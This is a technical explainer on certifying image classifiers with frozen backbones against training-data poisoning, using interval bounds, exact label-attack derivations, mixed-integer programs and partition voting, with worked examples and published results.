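At the first update, the untouched gradient is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. The five worst label changes move the average by 0.05 either way, so the gradient lies between −0.80 and −0.70, and the weight ends up between 0.32 and 0.33. That is exactly the true range. The interval method starts to fall behind at the second update:

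| Updates | True range of the weight | Interval method | True width | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.320 to 0.330 | 0.320 to 0.330 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.383 to 0.402 | 0.382 to 0.403 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.706 to 0.771 | 0.659 to 0.818 | 0.065 | 0.159 |
| 20 | 0.865 to 0.953 | 0.622 to 1.195 | 0.088 | 0.573 |
| 50 | 0.946 to 1.046 | −4.82 to 6.82 | 0.099 | 11.6 |

The trouble comes from the subtraction. In a real training run, the θ in the gradient is the same number as the θ it is subtracted from, so θ − 0.1θ is 0.9θ and the update shrinks any earlier difference by 10%. The interval update treats them as two separate quantities. It gets the new lower limit by taking the old lower limit and subtracting a gradient computed from the old *upper* limit, although no weight can be at both ends at once. The width therefore grows by 10% where it should shrink by 10%. With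 u for the width, the two rules are

$$u_{\text{true}} \leftarrow 0.9\,u_{\text{true}} + 0.01, \qquad u_{\text{interval}} \leftarrow 1.1\,u_{\text{interval}} + 0.01$$

The 0.01 is the width that poisoning adds at each update. Under the first rule, the width levels off at 0.1, while under the second it grows without limit.

Suppose the head predicts "disease" when the score is above 0.5, and the test photograph's feature is 1. The interval method certifies "disease" if training stops between update 5 and update 23, with the largest margin at update 14. From update 24 on it certifies nothing, even though the true range keeps moving away from 0.5 and the prediction becomes harder for an attacker to flip.

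*MIBP-Cert* (2024) identifies the same cause in neural networks. The subtraction in the update keeps widening the interval, often until training diverges. To limit this, the method computes the exact range for each update by mixed-integer programming, which treats the two uses of the weight as the same value within that update.

### Why many weights make it worse

In the one-weight case, the clinic could fix the problem by rewriting the update as 0.9θ + 0.1ȳ before applying intervals. That only partly works with 384 weights, because each weight's gradient depends on the score, which depends on all the weights, so uncertainty in any weight spreads to all the others.

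Suppose every feature is 1 or −1, and all the weights have intervals of the same width. With squared loss, each interval update multiplies that width by 1 + αd, where α is the step size and d is the number of features. With 384 features and a step size of 0.1, the width grows by a factor of about 39 per update. If the features were roughly uncorrelated, ordinary training at this step size would be stable, and the real effect of earlier poison would shrink. Cross-entropy slows the growth because its residuals stay between −1 and 1, but by the time their ranges are wide enough for this limit to matter, the certificate is probably worthless.

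Choosing the worst n examples separately for each weight loosens the bound further. Suppose there are 100 training examples, 50 with features (1, 0) and 50 with features (0, 1), and the attacker can change five labels by 1 each. In one update, changing five labels in the first group shifts the first weight's gradient by 0.05, and changing five in the second group shifts the second weight's gradient by the same amount. The interval includes both shifts at once, so on a test photograph with features (1, 1) the method allows the output to shift by 0.10 times the step size. With only five labels to change, the attacker can shift it by at most 0.05 times the step size.

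Sosnin and colleagues note that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than is typical. In their experiment on handwritten digits, they trained a linear classifier with only three updates, each on all 60,000 images. They first reduced the number of features from 784 to 32 with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data varies most. A label-only attacker cannot influence this step because it uses only the images, but a clinic facing a substitution attacker would have to compute the directions from data it trusts.

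### An exact answer for labels and squared loss

When the attacker can change only labels and the head trains with squared loss, the clinic doesn't need intervals at all. The result below is an original derivation, checked against the one-weight example. It starts by writing one update of a linear head with the terms collected:

$$\theta^{(t)} = (I - \alpha H_t)\,\theta^{(t-1)} + \frac{\alpha}{b} \sum_{i \in B_t} y_i\, z_i, \qquad H_t = \frac{1}{b} \sum_{i \in B_t} z_i z_i^{\top}$$

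B_t is the batch at update t, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. The matrix H_t contains only features. The backbone is frozen and the attacker can't touch the photographs, so H_t is the same for every dataset in 𝒯(D). Every update multiplies the old weights by a known matrix and then adds each label in the batch times a known vector. Labels never multiply each other, however many updates there are. After T updates the weights are therefore *affine* in the labels, meaning a fixed part plus a weighted sum:

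$$\theta^{(T)} = a + \sum_{i} c_i\, y_i$$

The vector a and the vectors c_i do not depend on any label. The clinic can compute the c_i as it trains, starting each at zero. At each update, it multiplies every c_i by (I − αH_t), then adds (α/b) z_i to c_i for each example i in the batch.

A test photograph with features z* gets the score

$$s^* = z^* \cdot a + \sum_i g_i\, y_i, \qquad g_i = z^* \cdot c_i$$

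So g_i is how much the score on this photograph changes when label i changes by 1. An attacker who can move n labels by up to ν does the most damage by picking the n labels with the largest |g_i| and moving each one as far as possible in the harmful direction:

$$\max |\Delta s^*| = \nu \cdot \operatorname{top}_n \big\{ |g_i| \big\}$$

The effects of the labels add together, so sorting the coefficients solves the problem exactly. For a single prediction, the method is sound and complete. The clinic can also find the exact range of any single weight by sorting that weight's entries in the c_i.

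In the one-weight example, every label has the same coefficient after 10 updates, about 0.0065. Moving five labels by 1 each shifts the score by at most 0.0326. The nominal score is 0.7385, so the range is 0.706 to 0.771, which matches the table.

If labels can only be 0 or 1, the attacker can only flip them. Flipping label i from 0 to 1 changes the score by g_i, and flipping it from 1 to 0 changes the score by −g_i. The clinic sorts these changes from most to least harmful and adds them up until the prediction would change. The *certified radius* is the number of flips just before that point. In the example, the 36 most harmful flips leave the score above 0.5 and the 37th takes it below, so the radius is 36. The interval method, run separately for each budget, certifies the same prediction only up to 21 flips.

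The coefficients add up an example's influence over every update that used it, so n is the poisoning budget for the whole dataset, even if the clinic trains in small batches for many passes. With two or more classes, the clinic trains one set of weights per class on 0-or-1 labels. It then applies the same sorting step to the gap between the predicted class and each rival class.

When a prediction fails this test, the sorted list shows which labels the attacker would need to change, so a specialist could recheck those photographs first. An interval method doesn't produce such a list because its worst case may not correspond to any real attack.

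*Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (2022), a close precedent, gives an exact certificate for least squares when the weights come from the formula θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy instead of gradient descent. The formula is also linear in the labels, and the method uses this to find the labels whose changes move a prediction the most. The gradient descent version matters when the clinic stops training before the weights settle, which is common. If gradient descent runs to convergence on data where the formula applies, the two versions should give the same coefficients.

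### Where the exact answer stops working

With cross-entropy, the first update is still affine in the labels, because the starting weights and so the starting probabilities are fixed. The second update is not affine, because the probabilities are now a nonlinear function of weights that depend on the labels. The effect of changing one label then depends on which others have changed, so the five labels with the largest individual effects may not be the worst five together. A clinic that wants the exact result could train with squared loss on 0-or-1 labels and check on trusted photographs whether this reduces accuracy. If it does, the clinic has to use intervals, tighter but slower mixed-integer methods such as those of Sosnin and colleagues, or random label noise.

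The argument fails when the attacker changes photographs, because this changes H_t. The attacker's choices then appear in a matrix that multiplies the weights at every update, so earlier changes multiply later ones. The argument therefore doesn't cover bounded or substitution attackers.

This method fails if a second layer is also trained, even if the attacker cannot change the photographs. The last layer's inputs then depend on trained weights, which depend on the labels, so the score contains products of two quantities that the attacker can influence. A LoRA adapter has the same problem because its update is the product of two trained matrices.

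Momentum, weight decay and a preset schedule of shrinking step sizes all keep the weights affine in the labels, but gradient clipping and the Adam optimizer, which rescales each step by the size of recent gradients, do not. The clinic also can't use the possibly poisoned labels to choose the step size or decide when to stop training, because the derivation treats those choices as fixed.

### What it costs to run

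Interval arithmetic costs at most about four times as much as the ordinary calculation. In practice, the overhead has varied a lot. Sosnin and colleagues timed single updates in their 2024 experiments on a server with two data-centre graphics processors:

| Task | With certificate (seconds) | Ordinary training (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.1 |
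| Handwritten digits | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Retinal scans | 0.96 | 0.10 | 9.6 |
| Steering a car | 53 | 42 | 1.3 |

The reported overhead is typically less than double, but the retinal run, the closest of the four to the clinic's problem, took almost ten times as long as ordinary training. Even so, each update took less than a second. CROWN, which a linear head doesn't need, takes much more computation than plain intervals for wide networks, because its computation grows with the cube of a layer's width instead of the square.

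The clinic's head has only 770 parameters, so with all 8,946 photographs in each batch, one update involves about 6.9 million gradient ranges, which an ordinary laptop could probably handle. Repeating the training takes more computation. The interval depends on n, ε, ν and κ, so each new attacker needs a new certified run, and a curve of certified accuracy against budget needs one run per point. The certifier can also cover any data order, instead of one fixed order, by taking the worst examples from the whole dataset at each update rather than from the batch, but the limits get wider.

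With 384 features, the exact label-only method stores the vectors c_i as 3.4 million numbers, the same amount of storage as the features need. Updating these vectors takes about 1.3 billion multiplications per training step. After training, each test photograph needs only one more pass over the 3.4 million numbers and a sort. This gives the certified radius, so one calculation covers every budget.

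## How much tighter the bounds become when the rest of the model is frozen

Sorting the labels gives exact answers only when the attacker changes only labels and the loss is squared loss. For any other attacker or loss, the clinic needs parameter intervals, which help only while they stay narrow. Simple arithmetic shows why freezing the backbone keeps them narrower. It is harder to establish how much narrower they get in a real network, because the published experiments mostly vary other things.

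### What freezing removes from the calculation

Each layer multiplies its weights by the numbers coming from the layer before, and under poisoning both can be uncertain. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, give a rule for such products. If a weight lies within r_w of m_w and a feature lies within r_z of m_z, their product lies within r of m_w m_z, where

$$r = |m_w|\,r_z + r_w\,|m_z| + r_w\,r_z$$

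For a weight of 2 give or take 0.1 and a feature of 3 give or take 0.2, r is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.02 = 0.72. If the backbone is frozen and the photograph is unaltered, r_z is 0 and only the middle term is left, so r is 0.3.

Freezing tightens the bounds more in deeper models. If a model has ten layers with one weight each, and every weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, an input of 1 can produce an output anywhere from 0.9¹⁰ (about 0.35) to 1.1¹⁰ (about 2.59). If the first nine weights are frozen at 1, the output lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Training also computes gradients backward through the layers, which multiplies ranges again at each layer. With a frozen backbone, that backward calculation stops at the head.

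The number of weights matters too, since the interval method lets every weight take its worst value at once. Suppose each of the head's 384 weights for one class is about 0.05 in size and uncertain by 0.001, and every feature is 1 or −1. The score is then uncertain by 384 × 0.001 = 0.384. Suppose the layer before the head is also trained. It has 384 × 384 weights, also uncertain by 0.001, and its inputs are 1 or −1. If we ignore the activation function between the layers, each feature becomes uncertain by 0.384 and the score by about 7.9, which is about 20 times as much. An attacker with ten wrong labels couldn't push all 147,840 weights to their worst values together, but the interval bound includes that case.

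### A second trainable weight

The one-weight example can show how this plays out over training. As before, there are 100 labels equal to 1, the attacker can move five of them by up to 1, and the step size is 0.1. The score is now the product of two trained weights, v in an earlier layer and w in the head, and both start at 0.5. The score therefore starts at 0.25, as it did with one weight. The updates are

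$$w \leftarrow w - 0.1\,(wv - \bar{y})\,v, \qquad v \leftarrow v - 0.1\,(wv - \bar{y})\,w$$

At the first update, the residual wv − ȳ lies between −0.80 and −0.70. Multiplying it by exactly 0.5 gives a gradient between −0.40 and −0.35, so both weights end up between 0.535 and 0.540. At the second update, the residual lies between −0.764 and −0.658 and now multiplies an uncertain weight, so each weight ends up between 0.570 and 0.581.

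After 10 updates, the interval method puts the score between 0.617 and 0.836, a width of 0.22, compared with 0.16 for one weight. The true ranges come from training once with the average label fixed at 0.95 and once with it fixed at 1.05.

| Updates | True width, one weight | Interval width, one weight | True width, two weights | Interval width, two weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.159 | 0.087 | 0.220 |
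| 20 | 0.088 | 0.573 | 0.109 | 2.196 |

At 10 updates, the two-weight model's interval is wider mostly because the model is more sensitive to the labels, which makes its true range about a third wider than the one-weight model's. By 20 updates, its true range is only 24% wider, but its interval is almost four times as wide.

If the head predicts "disease" for scores above 0.5, the interval method certifies the two-weight model only if training stops between update 7 and update 16. With one weight, it certifies the model at any stopping point from update 5 to update 23. Training the extra weight roughly halves the number of stopping points the clinic can use.

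### Width, depth and batch size

Sosnin and colleagues (2024) varied the size of the trained model directly in an experiment on household electricity use. They trained small, fully connected networks to predict power consumption from 11 measurements, in one pass through about two million records. The standard network had one hidden layer of 50 units and was trained in batches of 10,000. In each batch, the attacker could change the measurements in up to 100 records by 0.01 but couldn't change the labels. The researchers tracked certified limits on the test error during training.

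Making the network wider or deeper loosened the limits. Larger batches tightened them, because the same 100 records have less influence in a batch of 10,000, where they are 1% of the data, than in a batch of 1,000, where they are 10%. Larger batches also mean fewer updates per pass, which probably helped too. A higher learning rate made the model learn faster, but the limits also loosened faster.

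The experiment trained every layer in every run, so it doesn't test the effect of freezing. A deeper network has more trainable weights and more layers that the attacker's edits to the measurements have to pass through, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

The batch-size result is more directly useful to the clinic, which can easily train the head on all 8,946 photographs at every update. Doing the same while training all 22 million backbone weights would take far more memory and computation. Freezing the backbone therefore makes it practical to use the batch sizes that give tight limits.

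Sosnin and colleagues also attacked the electricity model to see how close real damage came to the limits. In one test, the attacker changed 2,000 random records in each batch by up to 0.02, choosing changes to push particular weights as far as possible. The poisoned weights stayed close to the clean ones, well inside the certified intervals. In another test, the attacker replaced records with randomly labeled copies of one target record to stop the model from learning it. The damage stayed within the limits, which were again not tight.

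These simple attacks chose their records at random. A better attack might have come closer to the limits, so the tests don't show how much of the gap is due to loose bounds.

### From interval arithmetic to exact programs

In 2024, *FullCert* and the first version of Abstract Gradient Training introduced the idea of following intervals through a whole training run. *FullCert*, by Lorenz and colleagues, considers an attacker who can change every feature of every training input, and of the test input, by a small amount. It uses intervals because they are quick to compute and easy to multiply, which matters when the calculation covers every forward and backward pass of training. Abstract Gradient Training, by Sosnin and colleagues, covers a wider range of attackers, including those who alter only a limited number of examples and those who replace examples entirely.

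Intervals forget where numbers came from, as a small network in *MIBP-Cert* illustrates. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 2, and computes

$$\max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) - \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2)$$

Interval arithmetic bounds the first term between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 4, so it bounds the output between −4 and 2. The true range is −4 to 0, since the output can't be positive when x₁ − x₂ is never larger than x₁ + x₂. The interval method gives a looser upper bound because it allows x₁ to be 2 in the first term and 0 in the second.

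*MIBP-Cert*, first named BiCert in 2024, is by the same three researchers as *FullCert*. It writes one training update as a mixed-integer program, a set of equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, for example to record whether each unit in the network is on or off. A solver then finds the smallest and largest value each weight can have after the update. The next update starts from those limits, so the method is exact within an update but still loses information between updates about how the weights depend on one another.

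The solver has to run twice per weight at every update, which would mean solving 1,540 programs for the clinic's head and about 44 million for the whole backbone. The method is therefore usable on such a model only if the backbone is frozen.

Sosnin and colleagues instead put the entire training run into one program. They tested this on 128 training points from half-moons, a standard toy dataset in which two classes of points form interlocking crescents. They computed nine fixed features from each point's two coordinates, using terms up to the third power, and trained a linear classifier with 10 weights on those features. Because the features never change, this matches training a linear head on a frozen backbone. Training took 14 updates with batches of 64, and the attacker could flip a single label.

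With one flipped label, there are only 128 possible attacks, so it was possible to retrain on every poisoned dataset and find the true range of each weight. The exact program found the same ranges, and a real label flip reached each limit. Enumeration is easier here, but it soon becomes impractical with more flips, as there are about 265 million ways to flip five of the 128 labels.

The next table gives the total width of the 10 weight intervals and the computing time. All the programs used hinge loss, which penalizes a classifier for points on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. A program can represent hinge loss exactly, but not cross-entropy.

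| Method | One update at a time | All 14 updates together |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 in 2.2 seconds | – |
| Linear program, with fractions allowed and products approximated | 311.3 in 66 seconds | 207.7 in 157 seconds |
| Quadratic program, with fractions allowed and exact products | 296.4 in 4,418 seconds | 201.9 in 33,157 seconds |
| Mixed-integer program, with products approximated | 207.5 in 355 seconds | 16.6 in 9,020 seconds |
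| Mixed-integer program, with exact products | 198.5 in 290 seconds | 15.3 in 3,240 seconds |

The exact program took 54 minutes and produced intervals 22 times narrower than those from interval arithmetic, which took about two seconds. Most of that gain came from solving all the updates together. Solving each update exactly but passing only the limits to the next, as *MIBP-Cert* does, still left the intervals 13 times too wide. So interval arithmetic can be very loose even with 10 weights and fixed features, especially on a dataset this small, where one label is a large part of a batch.

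The faster programs save time by relaxing the problem. For instance, allowing fractions lets the attacker half-flip two labels instead of flipping one, which no real attacker can do. The relaxed programs are still sound because they include every real attack. But in this experiment, allowing fractions lost more than half of the improvement, while approximating products lost very little of it.

The products mattered so little because the features are fixed. The approximation replaces a product of two unknown numbers with linear limits, which are exact if either number is at one end of its range. A label that can take only two values is always at one end. With fixed features, every product in this program involves such a label, so the approximation should lose nothing, and the gap between 16.6 and 15.3 probably comes from the one-hour limit on each solver run. If an earlier layer were also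 trained, the program would multiply weights by features that also depend on weights. Neither number would generally be at an end of its range, so the approximation would lose accuracy.

Sosnin and colleagues also tried solving a few updates at a time. Windows of five updates gave a total width of 52.2 but took about 15 hours, far longer than solving all 14 updates together, even though shorter windows make smaller programs. One likely reason is that each window starts from uncertain weights, which makes its program harder to solve.

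Even with exact limits for every weight, a small gap remained between the certified predictions and the truly safe ones, because no single attack pushes all the weights to their limits together. The clinic can close this gap if the head is linear, because a test photograph's score is then a weighted sum of the final weights, and the solver can search for the lowest possible score directly. This takes one program per photograph and rival class instead of two per weight. It doesn't work if the backbone also trains, because the score is then no longer a weighted sum of the weights.

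Even with a frozen backbone, the clinic's program is large. The half-moons program needs 896 yes-or-no variables, one for each example at each update, to record whether the hinge loss is active. With 8,946 photographs in every update, the clinic would need 125,244 variables for the same 14 updates. It would probably have to use squared loss and sorting for label attacks, and intervals for everything else.

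### Retinal scans

The experiment closest to the clinic's situation is the one on retinal scans in Sosnin and colleagues' 2024 paper. It used OCTMNIST, a public collection of 97,477 scans of 784 pixels each, showing healthy eyes and three kinds of abnormality. The model had to tell normal scans from abnormal ones. It was the small network with two convolutional layers, followed by a dense layer of 100 units.

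The researchers first trained the whole network without scans of drusen (deposits beneath the retina), the rarest abnormality. They then froze the convolutional layers and trained the dense layers on batches of 6,000 scans that included drusen. Only the drusen scans could be poisoned, and the certified run made just two passes through the data.

They compared the certified accuracy with the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. This is a sensible test because poison in the new data can't affect a model that never trains on it. If the certified accuracy is lower, the clinic would have a better guarantee without fine-tuning.

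The guarantee against label changes alone reached that level at about 600 wrong labels per batch. Across the whole dataset, 600 wrong labels would be about 8% of the 7,754 drusen scans. According to the main text, drusen scans made up half of each batch, but an appendix gives the share of new data, meaning the drusen scans, as 30%. If the appendix is right, 600 labels would be a third of the drusen scans in a batch instead of a fifth.

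When the attacker could change only the images, the guarantee fell below the pretrained model's accuracy at an ε of 0.02 (about 5 of the 255 brightness levels, on a scale from 0 to 1) on about 500 scans. The guarantees were even weaker against an attacker who could change both images and labels without limit.

For that last attacker, Sosnin and colleagues write that a higher clipping level κ increased certified accuracy and reduced ordinary accuracy. The bound 2nκ/b suggests the opposite, since a higher κ gives each poisoned scan more influence. They may have meant stronger clipping, which is a lower κ. A clinic that wants to use clipping should measure the effect on its own data.

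They also mislabelled random drusen scans as healthy and retrained the model. Accuracy dropped significantly but stayed within the certified limits. An attacker who picked the scans more carefully would presumably lower accuracy further.

### Why the backbone needed robust pretraining

Freezing the backbone removes the uncertainty in its weights but not in its inputs, so Sosnin and colleagues pretrained the retinal network to resist small input changes.

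In the product rule, a frozen weight has r_w = 0, but the term |m_w| r_z remains, and the range still grows from layer to layer. If the worst-case change grows fivefold in every layer, an ε of 0.02 becomes 0.5 after two layers, which might be tolerable, but about 4.9 million after twelve, which is too large to certify anything. Robust pretraining keeps this growth small, and a network with only two convolutional layers has fewer layers in which the range can grow.

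Robust pretraining has limits even for a small network. The fall in certified backdoor accuracy at an ε of 0.009 occurred with no poisoned training data, so a tighter analysis of the head's weights wouldn't have prevented it. Sosnin and colleagues suggest using tighter methods to analyse the test input, which involves a single forward pass and takes much less computation than analysing a training run.

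A clinic that downloads an ordinary backbone can still certify against label changes and substitution, which don't require this analysis of the frozen layers.

Sosnin and colleagues did something close to this in a separate privacy experiment. They pretrained the same small retinal network in the ordinary way on images without drusen, then trained only the dense layers, with clipping and batches of 20,000. The experiment also included the film-review network.

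The aim was to hide whether any one person's data was in the training set. The usual method adds enough random noise to the model's answers to cover the largest change one example could cause. A prediction that stays the same after many substitutions is less sensitive to any one of them, so it needs less noise. Using certified stability to set the noise kept accuracy close to the noise-free level at privacy budgets up to ten times smaller than the usual method needs. (A smaller budget means stronger privacy.) The benefit was largest on the film reviews and on a simple synthetic dataset.

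These experiments show that certificates against substitution can be strong enough to be useful on an ordinary frozen backbone, but they don't show how many poisoned examples the clinic could tolerate.

### Steering a car

The steering experiment used a larger frozen part. Sosnin and colleagues started with PilotNet, a network that predicts a steering angle from a camera image. It has four groups of convolutional filters (24, 36, 48 and 64), followed by dense layers with 100, 50 and 10 units. They pretrained it on five driving videos, then trained only the three dense layers on a sixth, filmed in difficult light.

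The attacker could alter only the labels, which were recorded steering angles. In one case, the attacker could change up to 300 labels in each batch of 10,000 by up to 0.01. Fine-tuning improved predictions on the new video. The certified error grew as the attacker altered more labels, at a rate that depended strongly on the size of each change.

Each image in this experiment had 39,600 input values, but the images were clean, so the convolutional features were exact. The certifier multiplied intervals only in the dense layers, so image size mostly affected running time.

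Training was also short. The steering and retinal runs each made two passes through the data. Sosnin and colleagues divided the starting step size by 1 + ηt, where t counts the stages of the schedule, with η = 10 for steering and η = 5 for the retinal scans. At t = 1, the step size had already fallen to an eleventh of its starting value for steering and a sixth for the retinal scans. Later updates therefore added little to the intervals, but the model also learned little from them. This is easier to accept when a pretrained backbone already provides most of what the model needs.

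### Why many classes stay loose

Interval bounds on multi-class cross-entropy stay loose even when the rest of the model is frozen. Suppose a head for ten classes has scores that each lie between −1 and 1. To find the highest probability for one class, the certifier sets that class's score to 1 and the other nine to −1, which gives 0.45. It does the same for every class, so the ten upper bounds add up to 4.5, although real probabilities add up to 1.

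A two-class model can avoid this by using a single score. If that score lies between −1 and 1, the probability of disease lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and the probability of no disease is 1 minus that probability.

Wrong labels cause a similar problem. Changing a label from "3" to "8" affects the residuals of two classes. But the certifier computes limits for each class separately, and each time it must allow the altered example to have any of the ten labels. The resulting interval includes heads in which one wrong label has raised the scores of all nine wrong digits.

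Methods that give tighter bounds than intervals elsewhere don't help much with this loss. CROWN relies on linear bounds, and Sosnin and colleagues point out that linear bounds on these probabilities can be orders of magnitude looser than assuming that each one lies between 0 and 1. They therefore used intervals for the backward pass, even when they used CROWN for the forward pass.

For the handwritten digits, they tried to make up for this by shrinking the head. A linear head for ten classes has 7,850 weights when it takes all 784 pixels as input, but only 330 when it takes 32 features from principal component analysis. They compared their label-flipping certificates with published results for Deep Partition Aggregation, which takes a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data, and randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the labels.

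Abstract Gradient Training beat randomized smoothing when there were few flipped labels, but fell behind as the number grew. Voting beat Abstract Gradient Training at every number of flipped labels, but it used 3,000 models. Sosnin and colleagues put the total training time for those models at about 20 hours, compared with a few seconds for their own method. The comparison isn't controlled, because the voting models were also larger and less restricted in their training. Still, a clinic that needs certificates for ten classes and has enough computing power should probably consider voting first.

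### The comparison that would measure the gain

Sosnin and colleagues never certified the same pretrained network both with only its head trained and with every layer trained. The electricity experiment varies the size of networks whose layers are all trained, and the half-moons, retinal and steering experiments use only frozen features. None of them measures how much certified accuracy freezing the other layers adds.

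A fair test could train the retinal network twice, with and without freezing, from the same pretrained weights, with the same batches and against the same attacker. Each run would stop at the same ordinary accuracy. Matching accuracy is important because stopping earlier narrows the intervals whichever parameters are trained. If accuracy didn't match, a frozen model might be easy to certify only because it has learned less.

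Freezing could lower certified accuracy even though it tightens the bounds. Certified accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, and Verma and colleagues got their best result on their separate collection of retinal photographs by training every weight. If freezing lowers the clinic's ordinary accuracy by several points, its tighter intervals must make up for more than that loss to raise certified accuracy.

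The gain also depends on how long training lasts, so a single number would leave out a lot. In the two-weight example, freezing one weight makes the interval 1.4 times narrower after 10 updates and 3.8 times narrower after 20. An experiment would have to report the whole curve, giving both the number of updates and the attacker's budget.

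## Certifying by voting, label noise, privacy and trimmed distances

Parameter intervals widen because the certifier has to follow every weight through every update. The methods below avoid this by changing how the clinic makes predictions, so that the design itself limits the attacker's influence. They use the frozen backbone to compute fixed features. Once the clinic has stored these features, training another head takes very little time, which matters because some of the methods need hundreds or thousands of heads.

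### One head per shard

In partition voting, each training example can affect only one vote. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into k shards, trained a separate model on each, and took the answer with the most votes. They assigned each example to a shard with a hash function, a fixed rule for turning an example into a number. The rule uses only that example's content, so altering one example can't move the others to different shards.

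Adding or deleting one example changes one shard, and so at most one vote. A vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up narrows the lead by two, so a lead of 2n + 1 votes survives n changes. If N_c is the number of votes for the winning class c, the certified radius is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(N_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The last term accounts for ties, which go to the class that comes first in the list. Suppose 900 heads say "disease" and 300 say "healthy". After 299 changes, the vote is at worst 601 to 599. One more change could produce a tie, so the radius is 300 if ties go to "disease" and 299 otherwise.

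Levine and Feizi count each added or deleted example as one change. Replacing an example deletes one and adds another, perhaps in a different shard, so a radius of 299 covers only 149 replaced photographs. It covers all 299 if the clinic assigns photographs to shards by something the attacker can't alter, such as a record number issued in advance.

The clinic can also certify against a number of dishonest contractors instead of a number of altered photographs. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) points out that the argument works for any collection of objects an attacker might alter, as long as each one affects a single shard. If the clinic put all of a contractor's photographs in the same shard, a contractor who mislabelled 300 of them would change at most one vote. The clinic would need a lot of contractors for this to work.

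More shards raise the highest possible radius, k/2, but leave each head with less data. Levine and Feizi measured this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They compared SS-DPA, a semi-supervised variant in which all the heads share one set of features, with networks trained from scratch on each shard. The median radius is the largest budget at which at least half of the test images are certified correct.

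| Shards | Images per shard | From scratch: accuracy | From scratch: median radius | Shared features: accuracy | Shared features: median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | none | 89.0% | 392 |

The radii for training from scratch count added or deleted images, while those for shared features count changed labels. Even so, good features clearly help. With 50 training images each, the average network trained from scratch classified 23% of test images correctly, while the average linear head on shared features classified 76% correctly. Training all 1,000 heads took five and a half hours on one graphics processor, or about 20 seconds per head.

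SS-DPA's certificate covers only label changes, which affect neither the features nor the assignment of images to shards. Levine and Feizi trained the feature extractor on all 50,000 images without their labels, so an attacker who altered one image could shift the features that every head uses and perhaps change every vote. SS-DPA also sorts the images and assigns them to shards in turn, so an altered image could push others into different shards.

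The clinic doesn't have this problem, because its backbone finished training before any of the clinic's photographs arrived. It can use the ordinary hash rule on shared features and get a certificate against substitution.

The shards must also stay separate in every other respect. Levine and Feizi found a leak in published code they had reused. The code trained on a small subset but rescaled the images using constants from the whole training set. A clinic that centres its features on the average of all 8,946 photographs would make the same mistake. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sorted each shard and fixed the random seed.

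*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors if the trigger needs poisoned training data to work.

The clinic's main difficulty is having too little data. Tolerating 89 replaced photographs, or 1% of the dataset, takes at least 179 shards and a nearly unanimous vote, which would leave each head about 50 photographs to learn from. The best of the retinal models described earlier had an AUROC of only 0.758 on its own collection, so heads trained on so little data probably wouldn't agree often enough.

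*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least m clean examples to get an answer right, a dataset of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned examples roughly proportional to N/m. A good frozen backbone lowers m, which would raise this tolerance. If the conjecture holds, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the heads learn as efficiently as possible. But a constant factor can matter a lot in practice, and methods that analyse each head more closely have improved on plain voting.

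### Making better use of each vote

Plain voting ignores heads that voted for neither of the two leading classes. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every head votes for whichever of those two classes it scored higher.

Suppose the clinic grades disease on five levels and trains 100 heads. On one photograph, 40 vote for "moderate", 30 for "severe" and 10 for each of the other three grades. Plain voting certifies 4 changes, since a fifth could produce a tie. If 25 of the 30 heads that chose neither "moderate" nor "severe" prefer "moderate" in the run-off, it wins 65 to 35, and 14 changes cannot reverse that result. Eliminating "moderate" in the first round would take 15 changes, because two other grades would have to catch up with it. If "moderate" also beats each of the other grades by at least 30 votes head to head, the certified radius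 is 14.

Rezaei and colleagues reported gains in certified accuracy of up to 3 to 4 percentage points on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Run-offs sometimes also did better than Finite Aggregation, with about a thirty-second of the training computation. Finite Aggregation trains more heads and uses each example in several of them. With only two classes, the second round repeats the first, so run-offs don't help a clinic that only distinguishes disease from no disease.

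Plain voting also assumes that a single bad label can change any head's vote. EnsembleCert, which Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues introduce in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, replaces this assumption with each head's own radius against label flips.

If ten heads vote 8 to 2 for "disease", changing three votes produces a tie, so plain voting certifies the prediction against two flipped labels. Suppose each of the eight heads changes its vote only after at least 12 labels in its own shard are flipped. The attacker then needs at least 36 flips to force the tie, and the certificate rises to 35. If the heads need different numbers of flips, the certifier adds up the three smallest. With more than two classes, it solves a small knapsack problem, which takes polynomial time.

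With strongly regularized heads on CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert certified a median of 219 flips using 10 shards and 173 using 1,000. On handwritten digits, it certified 356 with 12 shards and 82 with 1,200. Fewer shards were better because these heads were already hard to change, and splitting the data made them easier to change. Both CIFAR-10 medians are below the best published vote, the 392 that Levine and Feizi reported with 1,000 heads, even though EnsembleCert's median is more generous because it covers only correctly classified images. The gain is therefore only over the same kind of head.

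### Exact certificates for kernel machines and wide networks

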